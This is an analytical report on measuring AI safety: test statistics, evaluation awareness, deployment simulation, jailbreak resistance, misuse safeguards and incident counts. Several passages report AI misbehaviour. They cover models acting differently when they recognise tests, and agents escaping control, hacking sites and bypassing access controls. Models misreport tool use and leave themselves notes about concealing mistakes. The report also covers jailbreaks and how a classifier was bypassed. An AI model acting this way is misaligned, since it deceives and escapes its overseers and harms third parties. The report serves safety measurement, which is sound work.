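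By September Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, rather than to the audit scores. In a post about those incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it is still hard to reliably identify the most concerning behaviours before release.

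### How many clean tests are enough?

Some failures would be serious enough that one in a million is too many. Suppose a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. Then:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05 whenever pn ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3, which means p ≥ 3/n

Testers who see no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, because if the rate were 3/n or higher, they would have at most about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A suite of 10,000 trials with no failures shows only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about 3 million trials with no failures. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so testers who see one would need about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

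The formula assumes the trials are independent. If testers run 300 scenarios 10,000 times each, they have 3 million trials, but the model may respond in nearly the same way each time it sees a given scenario. In the worst case, they learn about as much as they would from 300 trials, and the limit is 1% rather than one in a million. The formula also assumes testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles.

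A more basic problem is that 3/n is a limit on the failure rate under test conditions. Suppose a fraction q of real use consists of situations that the test left out, and the model fails in those situations at a rate r. Then:

rate in use = (1 − q) × rate in test + q × r

Even if a model never fails in the situations that a test covers, its failure rate in use is q × r, where q is the share of real interactions that are of an untested kind and r is the failure rate in those interactions. If one real interaction in a thousand is of an untested kind and the model fails in 1% of these, the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. That is ten times the limit of one in a million that 3 million clean trials seemed to establish, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal the error.

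### Models that recognise tests

Differences between test and use are especially worrying if a model can tell when it is being tested. This ability, called evaluation awareness, may change how the model behaves. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any number of tests and still misbehave in use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 can recognise tests. They collected records of the model's behaviour in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and in several standard tests, then showed each record to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the record came from a test. They also used one AI monitor to check the model's original reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another to check for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how someone might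 grade or oversee the model's actions.

| Source of the record | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

Scheming here means covertly working against the user or developer, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It mentioned being in an alignment test much less often. The last two columns count only what the model put into words, so its awareness may have been higher.

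Awareness of being tested can increase without training aimed at it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied o3, an earlier OpenAI model, over a part of its training that aimed only to improve capabilities and contained no alignment scenarios. During this period, the share of alignment tests that the model explicitly identified as tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. In the survey scenario, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change.

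OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on December 3, describes the company's current methods and discusses evaluation awareness. OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would in daily use.

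Other companies' models can also tell when they are being tested. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing group Neo Research found this ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Bharadwaj's summary on the Alignment Forum, the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute studied open-weight models and found that newer ones more often mention being tested, and that this makes them look safer than they are.

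*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Developers therefore can't assume that test awareness always makes models look better, or that a test result is a lower limit on misbehaviour in use.

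Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the models often misjudged what the test was for. Telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective substantially improved its results, and telling it an incorrect one substantially worsened them. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. An agent might, for example, assume that a test rewards finishing the task no matter what, and so ignore a warning it would have heeded in real use.

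By contrast, a small experiment on Anthropic's models suggests that a model may cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

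The two findings may be compatible. Telling a model that a benchmark measures "agent behaviour" comes close to telling it the objective, which also had a large effect in the OpenAI study. The models were also different. But together, the findings mean that developers can't correct a test result by adding a margin for evaluation awareness, since they may not know the direction of the error.

### Tests built from real usage

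Building a test from real users' messages makes it harder for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation. They take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of bad replies is their forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release. They later check the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations with the released model.

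GPT-5.2 labelled the simulated conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones (5.12% versus 5.38%).

Williams and colleagues applied the method to four OpenAI releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. They compared it with an existing OpenAI test that uses prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past. In 13 cases, a misbehaviour rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), while the existing test did so in 7 (54%), which is close to chance.

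Forecast rates also correlated strongly with the actual rates, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others, so a forecast could achieve a high correlation just by identifying which ones are common.

Assuming that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model gives a harder baseline to improve on. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but not overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know in advance which rates will change that much. The method therefore seems more useful for warning that a behaviour is about to become more common than for estimating how common it will be.

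The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from technical differences between the simulation and the live product. Williams and colleagues estimate that without such differences, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They found that the method would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, was released.

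Agents are harder to simulate because they act on outside systems. Letting an unreleased model change live files or send messages could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. They tried this on coding sessions by OpenAI staff and asked an AI judge to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. When the simulator had little information, the judge picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had more, including the original session, the code and records of past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

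The method still depends on accurate grading. For deception and similar behaviour, the grader judges what the model intended from its written reasoning. AIAIAI.FYI reported in December 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute had warned policymakers that methods for monitoring AI models are advancing too slowly compared with the models.

Outsiders face a further obstacle because only the developer has recent conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of older chatbot conversations. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. That is better than chance, but not reliable enough to settle whether a new model is safer than the last. Developers could also let outsiders into the company. The research lab Transluce said in November 2026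 that its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

Simulations based on real conversations can still miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including such a failure. Old conversations may also not prompt failures that a new ability or tool makes possible. OpenAI therefore presents deployment simulation as a way to study fairly common problems and keeps its traditional tests for rare ones, even though models recognise those tests most easily.

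## Are safeguards against misuse getting harder to break, and does that lower risk?

Simulations built from ordinary conversations provide little evidence about people who deliberately seek dangerous help, because such people are rare and try something else when a model refuses. As safeguards against them, developers train the model to refuse, and some add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of requests that the model should refuse, so someone who has one can get help with a whole project instead of a single question.

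Refusal benchmarks can't measure how hard it is to find a universal jailbreak, so experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attack models and record how long it takes to find one.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares how long experts took to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes, because an attack that was already public worked on it. The later one took over 7 hours, because the experts had to develop a new attack. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement", but notes that the institute's findings are not an assessment of real-world risks today.

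The comparison involves only two systems, and the institute doesn't name them or their developers. If different companies made them, some of the 40-fold difference may come from the companies rather than from progress over time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and gives two more comparisons that show how much it varies.

| What differs | Easier to break | Harder to break |
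|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Developer, latest models | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, so the 40-fold figure is weak evidence about safeguards against fraud or cyberattacks. Even for biological misuse, UK AISI had by December 2025 found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

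The improvement doesn't seem to be a by-product of models becoming more capable. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The corresponding correlation, about 0.31, is close to the 0.34 that Wang and colleagues found in their largest group of recent models. Davies attributes most of the progress to companies' investment in defences such as classifiers. Longer jailbreak times are therefore better evidence of successful safety work than a higher score on a benchmark that tracks capability, although they don't show which work caused the improvement.

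### Results from 2026

Safeguards still differed widely between developers in July 2026, when the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so the weaker models could probably have been much better protected without new research.

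The effort needed to break a safeguard may be better measured in money than in expert hours, because attackers can automate some of the work. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a computer does most of the searching, expert hours are a poor measure of the cost of an attack.

Any such result also depends on the attackers' skill. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on a report that Anthropic published in August 2026, concludes that the British institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. A more skilled team may break a model that another team could not, so the time a team needs is an upper limit on the time the best attacker would need.

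Hours and dollars don't measure how much damage a jailbreak makes possible. After redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a framework for rating jailbreaks by severity.

### Who the safeguards stop

A safeguard that is harder to break lowers risk only if it stops people who would otherwise have been more likely to cause harm. Over a given period, the number of attacks it prevents is roughly:

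attacks prevented = N × d × (1 − a) × u

N is the number of people who would try to use the model for an attack, d is the share of them that the safeguard stops, and a is the share of those stopped who will get equally good help elsewhere. u is how much the model's help would raise each person's chance of success. Multiplying the result by the severity of an attack gives the reduction in expected harm.

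In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people attempt an attack, and a model's help would raise each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. A safeguard stops 90% of them from getting that help, but half of those find an equally good alternative. The safeguard then prevents 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.0004 = 0.18 attacks on average. Strengthening it to stop 99% would raise this to about 0.2, while reducing the share who find an alternative from a half to a quarter would raise it to 0.27. If everyone it stopped found an equally good alternative, the safeguard would prevent no attacks, however long it took to break.

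The time to jailbreak affects only d, and is only loosely related to it. Seven hours of work is unlikely to deter a skilled person planning a biological attack. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, so the safeguard probably stops many people who lack skill or patience. But one skilled person can publish a jailbreak for others to use, and UK AISI's experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes by using a published one. Protection therefore also depends on how quickly the developer finds and fixes published jailbreaks.

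Some people do try to misuse models in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, describes a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research involved altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, and focused on how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, which is evidence that the safeguard worked, but the applicant could still have written the application alone or with another model.

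Safeguards also block people with good intentions, which the formula doesn't account for. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, requests to Fable 5 about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to another model, Opus 5. Professional biologists therefore can't yet use Fable 5 for research or drug development. If this slows work on vaccines or treatments, it offsets some of the reduction in risk.

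### What a successful attacker gains

UK AISI cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request doesn't show that the answer was accurate or that a novice could use it. Uplift studies address this by comparing novices who have an AI model with novices who have only the internet.

In one such study, UK AISI had non-experts write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. The institute considers a protocol infeasible if it lacks an essential component. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

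The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a 20% chance of success means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a probability of 1.175/2.175 = 54%. The absolute increase in success from using AI depends on how many people would have succeeded without it.

| Success with the internet alone (invented) | Success with AI at 4.7 times the odds | Range for 2.8 to 7.9 times |
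|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 20% | 54% | 41% to 66% |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% |

The whole interval is well above 1, so the AI very probably helped. But to build a weapon, an attacker would need materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as a feasible protocol. If nearly everyone still fails to meet one of these other requirements, better protocols will barely raise u. The institute has some evidence about laboratory skill from its internal studies, in which novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. That correlation doesn't establish that using the model more caused the success, since persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work.

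An uplift figure can also combine speeding up work that people could already do with enabling work that they couldn't. thezvi isn't very worried by the 1.42-fold uplift that Anthropic cites from a study of 2025 models. AI will speed up almost all intellectual work, thezvi argues, so the main concern is whether it lets people do things they previously couldn't do at all. That seems right for weapons, since saving an expert a few weeks changes much less than giving thousands of novices a new ability.

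A safeguard can deny an attacker, at most, the uplift that the model would provide. A successful universal jailbreak removes most of that protection. UK AISI found that jailbroken models give answers nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models without safeguards. Models also keep improving, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. As with a model's own misbehaviour, greater capability can outweigh better protection, so attacks could become more common even if fewer attackers get past the safeguard.

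### Other ways to get the same help

If one model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can switch to another. The FAR.AI results suggest that in July 2026 switching could cost less than $300, if Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was capable enough for the task. In that case, making Fable 5 even harder to break would have done little to stop attackers willing to switch.

Open-weight models offer a more lasting route to misuse than breaking a closed model's safeguards, because users can cheaply remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. Sometimes the model has no relevant safeguards to remove. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing.

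If open-weight models match a closed model some months after its release, a safeguard on the closed model can only delay access to its abilities:

delay = the shorter of (time to break the safeguard, time until an equally capable open-weight model appears)

Safeguards may delay a skilled attacker by a few hours, but they delay a novice who would never manage a jailbreak until open-weight models catch up with the safeguarded model.

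Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on the task. In December 2025, UK AISI put the lag at four months on an index of general ability and up to eight months on METR's tests of the length of tasks a model can complete. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2's safeguards, by contrast, were far behind those of the leading closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

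The lag between open-weight and closed models seems to be shrinking, but a better open-weight model may still trail the newest closed ones. Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint UK-US evaluation, found that it performed significantly below the most recent closed models.

None of these estimates is specific to biology, where the lag could differ. Developers of open-weight models might lengthen the lag by removing dangerous biological material from the training data. UK AISI describes early evidence that this can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how well this works in practice.

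The lag of four to seven months also limits how useful it is to keep making jailbreaks harder. At 40 hours a week, it equals roughly 700 to 1,200 hours of work. Once a jailbreak takes that long, adding more time would give almost no extra protection against an attacker who can wait for an open-weight model. A jailbreak time of seven hours is far below that limit, so there is still plenty of room for useful improvement.

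A safeguard that delays attackers by several months can still be valuable. Suppose unrestricted access to a new model would lead to 0.2 extra attacks a year, and an equally capable open-weight model will appear in six months. A perfect safeguard on the closed model would prevent 0.1 attacks on average over those six months and none afterwards. If developers protect every new model this well, attackers will stay about six months behind the best models.

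UK AISI notes that some people call this interval an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to patch software, strengthen rules or prepare health services before an ability becomes widely available. This can permanently reduce harm, but if defenders do nothing with the time, much of the harm may just happen later.

### A safeguard that was switched off

Testing how hard a safeguard is to break is useful for judging risk only if the safeguard is running. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that these classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and give feedback on them.

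Anthropic ran contractor chats without its bioweapon filters for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the company's normal reviews could not find the problem. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, many without checks that could stop someone seeking a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job testing its models.

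Anyone who did so would not have needed a jailbreak. In December 2025, while the gap was open, UK AISI named Anthropic's classifiers among the new defences that preceded the progress in safeguards. This finding is compatible with the gap, because a classifier that is very hard to break where it runs may not run everywhere.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. That seems reasonable, although the search could only find misuse that Sonnet 5 recognised.

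The episode also gives a rough upper limit on how common such attackers are. If none of 50,000 people tried to get help with a weapon, the 3/n rule puts the true rate below about 6 in 100,000. That limit would still allow 6,000 attackers among 100 million users. The contractors were paid to do assigned tasks and their employers knew who they were, so the rate among the general public could be higher.

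Anthropic later raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". It had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk at the time, and it wrote that the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

Anthropic had already found another problem on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outside tip led it to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the biological classifiers. thezvi remarks that there is a good chance that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers went around them instead of finding a jailbreak. Developers could test for this by sending known dangerous requests through every route to a model, including the accounts of contractors and staff, and recording the share that the safeguards block on each.

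## Do counts of incidents show whether AI is getting safer?

Misbehaviour rates and jailbreak times are leading indicators, so the harm that reaches people has to be measured separately. Incident databases try to record it. The best known is probably the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford University's annual AI Index uses it as its main source on incidents. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024.

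The total number of incidents in the database depends on what journalists write about and how the editors decide what to count, as well as on how dangerous AI is. It could therefore rise by 55% in one year without AI becoming more dangerous.

### How an event becomes an incident

People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, usually news articles, court filings or other public documents. An editor attaches each report to an existing incident or creates a new one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, adequate evidence, and harm or a credible near miss. The system must also have helped cause the harm, so editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

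These rules exclude failed benchmark tests, routine outages and demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited. The AI Incident Database lists some of these separately as "issues", meaning alleged harms that have not yet occurred or been detected.

The database counts an event once, even if more articles or a lawsuit follow, so heavy press coverage doesn't inflate the total. In 2024 it held more than 750 incidents based on over 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). An event that nobody writes about is never counted.

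Campaigns are harder to count because a single disinformation operation can add one incident or several to the total. Editors may create one record for the whole operation and others for events within it that are worth looking up separately.

An incident doesn't have to be severe to be counted. Atherton and McGregor exclude ordinary annoyance, but a corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension can count. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include a wave of scams that used deepfake videos to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong. Some of his fans sent money, and one woman nearly divorced her husband. If editors treat the scams as a single episode, the whole wave adds one incident to the annual total, the same as a corrected court filing.

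The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. It had averaged 326 a month over the preceding six months. The monitor also uses AI to explain why an event counts as an incident or only as a "hazard", meaning an event that could plausibly lead to harm. For example, OECD's *AI Misalignment Leads to Harmful and Violent Outputs in Language Models* (2026) classifies a research study as a hazard, with no actual harm reported. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* notes that conflicting definitions make it hard to compare research based on different databases.

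### Why the total can rise while AI gets safer

The AI Incident Database's annual totals have grown quickly since 2022.

| Year | Incidents | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2021 | Under 100 a year | |
| 2023 | About 149 | |
| 2024 | 233 | +56% |
| 2025 | 362 | +55% |

The 2023 figure is calculated from the 56.4% increase that Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) gives for 2024. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that editors keep adding incidents from past years, so all of these totals can change. The latest year is likely to be the least complete.

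The number of recorded incidents is roughly a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose that AI use and the share of harms recorded both grew by 30% in 2025. A 55% rise in recorded incidents would then mean that harm per use had fallen by about 8%, since 1.55 / (1.3 × 1.3) ≈ 0.92. If neither had grown, harm per use would have risen by 55%.

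Use of AI has grown. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at 53% within three years, faster than the internet or the personal computer at the same stage. Nobody knows what share of harms the AI Incident Database captures, or how that share has changed. Atherton and McGregor expect it to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. The database also has no fixed definition of an incident. It accepts or rejects reports under a growing set of rules, so part of any long-term trend may come from changes in the rules.

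### What to divide by

Aviation avoids much of this problem by dividing accidents by the number of flights or the distance travelled. The AI Incident Database's explanation of its criteria cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970. This shows that flying became safer even though many more people now fly. But such a rate also depends on good reporting. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* notes that US law requires the aviation industry to report incidents. Most entries in the AI database exist because someone chose to publish something.

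No single denominator would work for all of AI. Miles driven would suit self-driving cars, and the number of court filings would suit invented legal citations. The natural choice for chatbots is the number of conversations, perhaps restricted to a subject such as self-harm. For agents, it might be tasks attempted or hours worked without supervision. Companies hold most of these figures but rarely publish them in a form that outsiders could match to incidents.

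An incident rate with a poorly chosen denominator can be more misleading than a count alone. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked at over 180,000 AI transcripts that people had posted on X from October 2025 to March 2026. It found 698 scheming-related incidents, or about one in 260, according to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. But people tend to post a transcript because something strange happened in it, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. Reports also rose 4.9-fold over the six months, though some of that rise could reflect greater public interest in misbehaving agents.

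A survey can provide a better denominator because it also covers organisations that had no incidents. The AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% said yes. Those organisations also reported how many incidents they had.

| Number of incidents | 2024 | 2025 | Average assumed here |
|---|---|---|---|
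| 1–2 | 42% | 29% | 1.5 |
| 3–5 | 30% | 50% | 4 |
| 6–9 | 13% | 13% | 7.5 |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% | 12 |
| Unknown | 5% | 0% | Left out |

With these assumed averages, an affected organisation had about 4.3 incidents in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025. Since 8% of organisations were affected, that is roughly 34 incidents per 100 organisations in 2024 and 35 in 2025, which is no real change. Many more organisations reported three to five incidents, but fewer reported ten or more, and the two changes nearly cancel out. Stanford HAI describes the same answers as an increase because of the rise in the three-to-five group. If the average for organisations reporting ten or more were 20 instead of 12, the rate would fall slightly, from 42 to 40 per 100 organisations.

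So the survey suggests that the rate of incidents per organisation stayed flat over the same year in which the AI Incident Database's total rose by 55%. This estimate is very rough, because rounding alone could move the 8% figure by more than the difference between the two years, and the averages rest on the small minority of respondents who reported incidents. The survey left out China and could only include incidents that business leaders had noticed and were willing to admit. It also misses most harm to people outside these organisations, such as victims of fraud. If the average organisation used AI more in 2025, a flat rate per organisation would mean a lower rate per use.

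In 2025, 25% of respondents said their responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% in 2024. That is weak evidence that the policies worked, since the share of organisations with incidents did not fall.

### A harm with better records

AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery is easier to track than most AI harms because specialists look for it and classify it under a legal definition. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to get it removed, counted 13 photorealistic AI videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Casper and Mindermann cite this as a rise of more than 26,000%. The percentage is so large partly because the 2024 count was close to zero, and analysts find more when they search harder. But extra searching is unlikely to explain a 260-fold rise, so the amount of material almost certainly grew substantially.

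No safeguard or law visibly slowed the rise over those two years, but the totals couldn't reveal a moderate effect. The charity found 3,440 videos in 2025. If safeguards had prevented half of the videos that year, it would have found 6,880 without them, but the total alone wouldn't show that difference. Monthly counts from before and after a law took effect would be better evidence, especially alongside counts from a country without such a law. Even a very effective safeguard on a commercial video generator might barely change the total if offenders use open-weight models.

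A safeguard's effect is easier to see when a company suddenly weakens it. In July 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok shared examples of it producing antisemitic statements and praise for Adolf Hitler, shortly after an update relaxed its safety filters. xAI removed the content and temporarily suspended Grok's text responses. The timing is fairly good evidence that the stricter filters had been preventing such output, but an annual count may record the whole episode as a single incident.

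### OpenAI's 19 cases

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped its control and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack but did not at first disclose another incident, in which its agents had taken over a German-language coding wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, starting in mid-May. Outside researchers documented that incident. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had chosen not to publish the case because it resembled others it had already shared. That September, Fortune (2026) reported that further outside data showed agents reaching more websites, including one at Vanderbilt University.

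On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would disclose such behaviour and included six reports. By October 16, its disclosure page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 had happened in May or June. The count rose that autumn because OpenAI published more, so the rise is not evidence that its agents had become far more dangerous.

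When the cases are sorted by when they happened, misbehaviour instead appears to have peaked in May or June and then fallen. That could also be wrong, because if cases usually take months to find, the most recent months will always look safer than they were. All four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October had happened in June, and the company did not know about three of them until August or September. A simple correction would scale up the recent counts. If OpenAI typically finds half of its cases within three months, four known cases from three months ago suggest a total of about eight.

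Whether a case is found depends partly on luck. In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI grader checking the agent's work did not consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. OpenAI has since extended its misalignment monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, and blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. The wider monitoring should reveal more cases and the internet block should prevent some, so the count of future cases could rise or fall even if both changes work as intended.

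A "case" is not a consistent unit either. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one report in which a model left itself notes not to be subservient to humans 27 times. In another report, a different model left itself notes about concealing mistakes "many" times, according to OpenAI. OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams called the 27 occurrences relatively infrequent. He may well be right, but readers would need the number of training runs or tasks to judge for themselves.

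Ranking developers by published cases would also be unfair to the ones that publish. A company that monitored nothing would have no cases to disclose and would rank first. Disclosure is voluntary, so a company could also improve its rank by staying silent about a case, as OpenAI did at first about the wiki.

The time between an event and its discovery, which should fall as monitoring improves, is harder to distort in this way. So is the share of cases that outsiders found before the company disclosed them. If OpenAI published twice as many cases next year but found nearly all of them itself within days, that would be a good sign about its monitoring, though not proof that its agents behaved better. The severity of the cases would be better evidence of how the agents behaved.

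### Near misses and mandatory reports

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not. Near misses are usually more common than accidents, so they can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm in its definition of an incident. It also treats the anonymity of reporters and what happens after a report as important design choices. Both matter particularly for near misses, because the staff responsible for one may be the only people who know about it.

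The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but only when something outside the system prevented the harm. If a worker cuts the power to a dangerously moving robot, the event qualifies. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually doesn't. This rule keeps out a great many trivial events, but it also keeps out most of the occasions on which a built-in safeguard worked. To measure how well safeguards perform, someone would need to record both outcomes:

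share stopped = events stopped by safeguards / (events stopped + events not stopped)

Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 forbidden actions in one year and its safeguards stop 900 of them. The next year, the agents attempt 3,000 and the safeguards stop 2,850. The share stopped has risen from 90% to 95%, but the number that got through has also risen, from 100 to 150. A database that records only the failures would show a 50% increase but not the improvement in the safeguards.

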